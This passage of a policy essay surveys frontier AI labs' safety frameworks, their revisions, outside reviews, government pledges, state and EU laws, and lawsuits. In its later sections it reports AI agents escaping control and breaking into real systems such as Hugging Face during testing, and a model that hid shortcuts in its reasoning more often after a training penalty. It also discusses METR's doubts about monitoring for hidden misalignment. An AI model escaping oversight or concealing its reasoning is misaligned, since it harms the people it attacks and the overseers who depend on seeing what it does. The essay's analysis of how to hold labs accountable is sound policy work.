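| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% |
| Cohere (lowest) | 8% | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% |
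| Median of all twelve | 18% | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% |
| Best practice on every criterion | 54% | 75% | 54% | 39% | 47% |

These scores are low partly because the standard is so high. Aviation had decades of accidents to learn from, and Stelling and colleagues call their benchmark aspirational. The bottom row gives a more useful comparison. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so most companies could promise much more without inventing new practices. The gap is widest in governance, where Google DeepMind, one of the richest and most experienced labs, scored 12%.

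Some individual results are more worrying than the totals. Nine of the twelve companies scored zero on looking for kinds of risk that nobody has identified yet. The median score for safeguards against losing control of an AI was 6%, because companies mostly described research they hoped to do. No company promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. The companies did best on setting out how they decide whether to develop or release a model, with ten scoring at least 50%.

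The study discloses its limits. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company, which came third with 24%. The scores measure whether a commitment exists, not whether it is any good, so a company could set a threshold far too high and lose no points. Some of the texts are now out of date because Anthropic and Google have both published new versions.

The study's most important caveat is that a company's conduct can be better or worse than its text suggests. A cautious legal department might keep good practices out of a public document, while another company might promise a lot and not follow through. xAI committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results, but it released its Grok 4 model without a model card, a document describing a model and its test results.

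The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index of December 2025, which considers research, testing and disclosure as well as written promises, gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and Meta and xAI a D. No company got better than a D for its plans to prevent existential disasters. The institute isn't neutral, because it campaigns for tighter control of AI, but outside experts assign the grades. Google DeepMind appears to do better when judges count more than its written promises. AI Lab Watch, another scorecard, gave it 20% and Meta 5%, whereas Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead.

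### Changes at Google DeepMind and xAI

Two companies replaced their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were working, which let them compare the versions line by line. In September 2025 Google DeepMind (2025) announced version 3.0 and wrote that it had "sharpened" its definitions of the critical levels. The study found several changes in the opposite direction:

- Version 2.0 gave doubling the 2020–2024 rate of AI progress as an example of dangerous acceleration. Version 3.0 mentioned only "historical rates".
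- Version 2.0 named three councils that might review decisions. Version 3.0 replaced them with the "appropriate governance function".
- Google had written that it "will" update a safety case through further testing and revised threat models. In version 3.0 it "may" do so if it considers this necessary.
- Google added the argument that a release is more acceptable if competitors' models already pose a similar risk.

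Version 3.1 kept the vaguer definition, the unnamed body and the comparison with competitors. It also made improvements, including the tracked levels and stronger recommended security for three of the critical levels. Google's change log lists six changes in version 3.1 but gives only dates for the earlier versions, so readers have to compare the documents to find out what version 3.0 removed.

xAI's changes are harder to excuse. Its draft of February 2025 committed it to having outside experts test its safeguards, and to notifying law enforcement "immediately" in certain emergencies. In the final version of August 2025, xAI wrote only that it "may" notify the authorities, and it no longer committed to the outside tests. The draft had also contained specific capability thresholds. According to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks,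 and the final framework a month later left them out. Perhaps xAI had good technical reasons for this, but it didn't publish any.

### Anthropic stops promising to pause alone

Anthropic originally committed not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards to keep the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe this as a commitment to pause. By version 2.2, however, Anthropic had reserved the right to lower its safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk publicly and press the US government to act.

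Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment. Anthropic now treats most of the stricter measures as recommendations for the whole industry and writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". According to Firstpost, Anthropic told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

Explaining the decision, Anthropic (2026) said it had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act. But its tests were inconclusive. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic can no longer argue that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't prove that the risk is high. A longer laboratory trial that it supported was also ambiguous. By the time such a study ends, the company usually has a more powerful model.

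Anthropic also doubted that it could meet its own highest standards alone. RAND describes its top security level, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its later safety levels to be easy to reach, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

Anthropic's main argument was that if one careful lab stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful lab would lose the ability to do useful safety research. OpenAI faced the same dilemma when it wrote its Charter. The argument is serious, although Anthropic acknowledged that the situation "has not yet arisen". The company gave up the commitment because it expected that keeping it would one day do harm.

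In return, Anthropic promised more disclosure. It publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as public targets rather than "hard commitments", and a Risk Report every three to six months. If a report covers a model that has reached the automated-research threshold and Anthropic has cut important information from the public version, an outside reviewer must examine it. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in the company, and they can publish anything except confidential details.

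Anthropic also kept a conditional duty to delay. If it has, or will soon have, a model above that threshold and no competitor is close, it will wait until it can make a strong case that the model is safe. If every competitor at that level can make such a case, Anthropic will hold back until it can too. Like OpenAI's stop-and-assist clause, these promises depend on knowing what rivals are doing, and Anthropic admits that it often won't know. Neither promise would require Anthropic to wait in what is probably the most likely situation, where several labs have similarly capable models and at least one lab is careless.

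### OpenAI's clause about careless rivals

OpenAI dealt with the same problem in April 2025 by adding an exception. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It must first confirm that the risks have changed and check that relaxing its requirements wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall danger of severe harm. It must also tell the public and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

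Under the clause, OpenAI can consider only systems that rivals have released, as Google does in its test for releasing a model. But OpenAI must tell the public when it uses the clause, whereas Google can consider rivals' models without saying so. The weakness is that OpenAI alone judges whether the conditions are met, at a time when it is probably losing customers to the rival. A joint standard among the labs would be better, but no lab can create one alone.

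### Learning or weakening

Anthropic presents its revisions as the result of experience, and some of them clearly are. In October 2024 it reviewed its first year under the policy and disclosed several lapses, including completing one set of tests three days late and leaving some basic techniques out of other tests. It then loosened a rule, allowing six months between assessments instead of three, because the shorter interval had led to rushed work.

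Critics think version 3.0 was different. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported that many close observers believed Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered all such commitments worthless. Part of the anger is that Anthropic had let people believe it had bound itself to pause. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on LessWrong, includes an acknowledgement that the company was responsible for that impression. One participant recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the company had bound itself in this way, often when defending it against the charge of breaking a vaguer promise.

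The timing partly supports the critics. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic reported that its newest model had not crossed an important threshold for automating AI research, but that ruling this out was getting harder. In May 2025, the same month it first applied a security standard to a model, it had excluded some insider threats from that standard. A company that revises a rule just before it becomes burdensome will look as if it is avoiding the burden, even when its reasons are good.

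Anthropic learned that capability tests are often ambiguous, which justifies replacing fixed lists of controls with arguments that experts can examine. It doesn't justify dropping the promise to pause, because a lab can be cautious when the evidence is unclear, as Anthropic says it was with biological risks. Anthropic dropped the promise because competitors and governments hadn't behaved as it had hoped. That may be a good reason, but the new policy is still weaker on the point that mattered most to the people who had trusted the old one.

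A published change log helps outsiders judge such cases. Anthropic's is the best of those discussed here, with marked-up comparisons for most versions and a long explanation of the largest change. Its framework had reached version 3.4 by July 2026, and not every revision since February loosened it. One revision let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an outside review and approve the reviewer. Another clarified that Anthropic may pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, but it was always free to do so and the clarification doesn't require it to pause.

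Even this log omits the most useful information: whether any model then in training or testing would have triggered the old wording. If one would have, the revision released the company from a duty it was about to face; otherwise, the company was probably planning ahead. A lab could disclose this in one sentence without revealing anything about how the model works.

### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

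Google has sometimes behaved worse than its framework suggests and sometimes better. On 25 March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without a model card. Within days anyone could use the model for free. Google published a short model card about three weeks after the release and a fuller one at the end of April.

Google told TechCrunch that the release was "experimental", that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish the documentation when the model became generally available. Outsiders want to see safety results before millions of people start using a model, whatever the company calls the release, though companies do need a way to try out unfinished products. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking a transparency pledge it had made at a government summit. Google told TIME that it was fulfilling its public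 commitments, and that its models, including Gemini 2.5, went through rigorous checks by the UK AI Security Institute and other outside testers.

Google hadn't broken its own framework, because the framework didn't require it to publish. This illustrates the gap that Stelling and colleagues found in the text. The tests may have been thorough, but for several weeks the public had only Google's assurance that they were.

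Google handled Gemini 4 Argon much better. On 30 September 2026 it withheld the model from the public for the time being, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). In October it published its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which runs to more than 90 pages, covers each area of the framework and includes independent external testing. Google reported that AI was automating some parts of its AI research but had not significantly accelerated it from end to end.

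*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) also disclosed that, in one training run, Google had accidentally penalised a model for writing about shortcuts in its reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Other labs can learn from this embarrassing mistake, which Google could easily have kept quiet. But Google's framework still doesn't oblige it to publish test results, so it could be less open about its next model without breaking a promise.

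### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR's review of 20 October 2026 is the best evidence on whether outsiders can check a lab's safety claims. It covered the part of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) in which Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims of their own. Anthropic claimed, among other things, that the models probably lacked strong abilities to act covertly, that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that its monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent most of the remaining serious harm.

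METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It had much less confidence in Anthropic's training and safeguards, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It also wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. This matters a lot for later models, because limited capability is the one reassurance that is certain to weaken as Anthropic succeeds commercially.

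METR had also seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the published report, and these led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Revealing this required a reviewer who could see the private material and criticise it publicly; more careful drafting of a framework could not have revealed it. DeepMind Health gave its panel a similar arrangement in 2016.

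Like that panel, METR can't block Anthropic's decisions. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer still decide whether to go ahead, and nothing in version 3.0 of the policy requires them to answer a critical review or delay a model because of one. Anthropic could require itself to reply in writing before it next releases a more capable model. This would be a small burden if its answers were good, and the next reviewer could check whether it had fixed the problems METR found.

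## From voluntary pledges to legal duties

METR could criticise Anthropic's risk report but, unlike a government or a court, it couldn't make the company act on the criticism. Since 2023 governments have collected promises from AI companies and then written some of those promises into law, and in 2026 two American states sued OpenAI over its safety claims.

### The White House and Seoul commitments

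In July 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

Two commitments were about safety. Companies would red-team their own models, which means attacking them to find dangers such as help with weapons or hacking, and would share what they learned about risks with governments and each other. Two were about security. Companies promised to protect model weights from theft and to reward outsiders who report flaws. The other four were meant to earn public trust. Companies would mark AI-generated audio and images, report what their models could and couldn't do, study risks to society such as bias, and use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change.

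The July version covered only models more powerful than the best then available, so a company that stayed slightly behind the leaders owed nothing under it. In September the White House changed the wording to cover any model more powerful than the signatory's own best one. The companies said they would follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. But nobody had the job of checking, as Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

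The Frontier AI Safety Commitments came out of a summit that Britain and South Korea hosted in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed at first and four more later. The signatories included the main American labs, Mistral from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu AI from China. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the model's risks below those thresholds.

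That last promise went much further than anything in the White House text, although each company chose its own thresholds. METR lists only twelve companies with published frameworks, so some signatories have not taken even the first step. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul pledge over Gemini 2.5 Pro, and they did so in an open letter because there was no formal procedure to use. Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its promise to pause unilaterally is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul text. Anthropic could answer that it still decides which risks are intolerable, and no independent body exists to judge whether that is enough.

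### What the White House signatories could prove

Wang and colleagues examined whether the 16 companies had kept their White House commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the original text. A company got a point only if its own publications up to 31 December 2024 showed it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 75.6% of them and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

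The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Amazon and Meta each got 66.7%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13.3%.

Companies scored highest on marking AI-generated audio and images, averaging 92.2%. This average is inflated because companies that made no such models got the points automatically. The eight companies that did make them averaged 83.9%, still higher than the average for any other commitment.

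Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in their summary and 22.9% in their results. The lower figure must be right, because the other five companies, none of which got full marks, couldn't have raised the average above 21%. Only Google and Inflection got the point for empowering their trust and safety teams, and only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps advertise them.

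These scores measure what companies disclosed, but only one of the eight commitments was a promise to disclose anything. A company might guard its weights well and say nothing about it, perhaps because the details would help a thief. The scoring was also generous, since a company could get a point for one helpful step even if it did something else that worked against the same aim. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection groups, although its encrypted messaging makes abuse harder to detect.

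The study also can't show whether the pledges changed anything. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69.0%, compared with 44.6% for the eight that signed in September 2023. Both groups had more than 15 months to comply, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing practices were closer to what the White House asked for. They recommended that future commitments specify what would count as keeping them, and that companies publicly report what they have done.

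The White House has since gone back to voluntary pledges. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on what it calls "Super Intelligence". It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord isn't legally binding, though Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering making it binding.

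### The laws in California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 was the first American law to turn frontier safety frameworks into a legal duty. Its main requirements apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and, with their affiliates, earn more than $500 million a year. They must publish a framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a report that includes a summary of how they assessed catastrophic risks. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use only internally.

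The law protects employees who work on serious risks if they report a danger to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities or to someone in the company with the power to act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. This gives staff some of what the 2024 "right to warn" letter called for. But the list of protected recipients leaves out non-profit evaluators such as METR, so the law wouldn't obviously have helped the researcher who says OpenAI fired him for how he communicated with METR.

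| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | European Union, AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main targets | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties above 10^25 operations |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
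| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties in August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

California's $1 million fine is only 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest companies covered, and hardly noticeable for Google. The law also defines reportable incidents narrowly. A loss of control counts if it causes death or injury. If nobody is hurt, a company generally has to report only if the model deceived its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's lawyers could therefore have made a serious argument that the Hugging Face break-in was not reportable.

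Under SB 53, a company can still weaken its framework without state approval, but it has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Seven weeks after the law took effect, Anthropic could therefore lawfully drop its promise to pause. But a company can't keep a strict framework on its website and ignore it, because failing to follow the published text is now a violation. This is an improvement on the principles of 2018, though it also gives a company's lawyers a reason to prefer "may" to "will", since a vague sentence is much harder to violate.

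New York's legislature passed a tougher bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban, cut the fines and brought the law close to California's, so New York's law also mostly regulates what companies publish and report.

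Illinois went further in checking companies' conduct with SB 315, which was signed in July 2026 and takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster described it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028. Auditors can compare a company's conduct with its documents, which the public can't do from the documents alone.

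### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act requires every company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, including companies based elsewhere, to publish a summary of its training data and have a copyright policy. The law presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if it took more than 10^25 operations to train, a tenth of California's threshold. The company must then test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, protect it against theft, and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office.

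A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon signed it in 2025. xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Under the safety and security chapter, a company gives the AI Office its safety framework and a report on each model, and records how and why it changes the framework. Most of this goes to the regulator rather than the public, so Europeans may learn less from it than Californians do from SB 53.

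The European law gives companies less room to weaken their safety commitments. A company may rewrite its framework, but it still has to reduce systemic risks, and the Commission can decide that its measures are inadequate regardless of what is in the framework. The Commission can also order the company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. It has had these powers only since August 2026, so we don't yet know how willing it is to use them against an American company.

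### Which old promises have legal force

| Promise of the late 2010s | Legal counterpart in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Test AI for safety (Google) | EU duty to test the largest models; Californian duty to publish risk assessments |
| Share lessons about what goes wrong (Partnership on AI) | Duty to report serious incidents to the authorities |
| Openness among researchers (Partnership on AI) | Whistleblower protection in California for some staff |
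| No AI for weapons (Google, DeepMind) | None |
| No surveillance that violates accepted norms (Google) | EU bans on a few uses, such as scraping photographs to build facial recognition databases |
| An independent board with power over AGI (DeepMind) | None that applies to labs in general |
| Cooperation instead of a race (OpenAI, Asilomar) | None |

No law matches the promises that would limit governments or change who controls a lab. Governments are reluctant to restrict their own armed forces, and the EU's law exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. The attorneys general's power over OpenAI doesn't extend to labs that were never charities, such as Google DeepMind. Companies are also nervous about agreeing to slow down together because of competition law.

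### California's case against OpenAI

A voluntary promise can also gain legal force indirectly. A company that tells customers it takes certain precautions, but doesn't take them, may have broken consumer law even if no law required the precautions. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, used this approach when he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in.

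In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models in secure environments under constant oversight. He says these statements were misleading because OpenAI had failed to follow its own policies and, in the weeks before the attack, had missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The first page of the complaint cites California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, both far older than SB 53.

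OpenAI told the California attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint says OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of them. Many of the others may have been minor, but outsiders can't tell. Attorney General Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoenas mostly with blog posts, public information and redacted messages.

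OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed technical report and a separate independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. Its spokesperson, quoted in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), complained that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab has identified. That is a fair point about the industry, since Anthropic, Google and Meta have all admitted that their models broke into real systems during tests, but it is no defence against the charge that OpenAI misdescribed its precautions.

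The state is seeking $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the two defendants would together owe $400,000. The total would be far larger if the court counted a violation for each person OpenAI misled. The court order Bonta is seeking probably matters more, because a judge could require specific safeguards and punish OpenAI for ignoring them.

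If California wins, labs will have to take their own assurances more seriously, and they may make fewer of them. Florida uses a similar theory in a suit it filed in June against OpenAI and Sam Altman. In the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the state alleges that OpenAI and Altman hid ChatGPT's risks and suppressed internal safety warnings. A lab that had promised nothing would be harder to sue for deception, though it could still face a nuisance claim if its agents attacked someone.

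### The nonprofits' suit

Four days before California sued, four non-profits asked the same San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models. The plaintiffs are Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI and the Irreplaceable Education Fund. They also rely on the Unfair Competition Law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs call five practices unlawful, including developing AGI and AI that improves itself.

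Much of the evidence from the advocacy groups suing AI companies consists of statements by the companies' leaders. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports that Dario Amodei put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at one in four, and that Elon Musk warned of "civilization destruction". These remarks make it hard for the companies to claim that nobody could have foreseen the danger, but they don't establish that building the models is illegal. A judge may well think that the legislature should decide whether to halt a whole industry.

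The plaintiffs also have to show that they were harmed themselves. California lets private parties sue under this law only if they have lost money or property, so the groups say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat. The state's supreme court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so the groups have a reasonable chance of being heard. But if executives' candid public warnings about risk become evidence against their companies, company lawyers will tell them to stop giving such warnings, and the public will lose one of its better sources on what the labs believe.

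### What the labs want from Congress

Amodei has asked for binding rules more often than any other head of a leading lab. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote that transparency laws and similar measures "are not enough". Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) that he wanted mandatory tests for risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research.

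In October Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Draft AI Safety Bill Pitched to Congress* (2026), the bill would have let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. California's law uses the same figures, but to define the catastrophic risks that a company has to assess and report. Anthropic's draft would also have let labs pay their own evaluators, provided the payment didn't depend on the result, and would have overridden some state laws.

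*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argued that Anthropic's draft bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which was already before Congress, and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than under existing law. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, answered that the text translated the June proposals for a few congressional offices and didn't include everything the company wanted. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) replied that a company shows what it would settle for when it circulates a bill. Anthropic said it would revise the draft, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

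Amodei's next proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), was considerably stronger. It set out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside the labs, speed limits on AI that builds better AI, and a managed pace for the most advanced models. He suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one, and wants the government to be able to block risky training. He still opposes a general pause, which he considers neither feasible nor desirable. Anthropic has started working with embedded evaluators without waiting for a law.

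David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry's leading companies shape the rules to suit themselves. Karpf had made a related objection from the opposite political direction in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He agreed with Amodei that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but noted that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and asked why the industry should be trusted to regulate itself.

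The charge is weak against the existing state laws, because a start-up with revenue below $500 million is exempt from most of their requirements. It is stronger against a speed limit, because slowing every lab down may preserve their current ranking, which would benefit a company near the front. But a limit on the most capable models would restrict the leader first and give the others time to catch up. The effect depends largely on details such as whether the limit applies to a fixed level of capability or to each company's own rate of progress.

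The fight over state laws is a better test of what the companies want. A single federal law would save them from following several different state laws, and asking for one is reasonable if it is at least as strict. A weaker law would release them from duties they already have. In November 2025, a bipartisan group of 36 attorneys general urged Congress not to override state AI laws, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025).

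Dario Amodei's latest proposals for regulating AI met with "a chilly reception outside Anthropic", according to Terry (2026, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*). Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and Stanton (2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*) expects them to try to pass a bill. They would still need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto.
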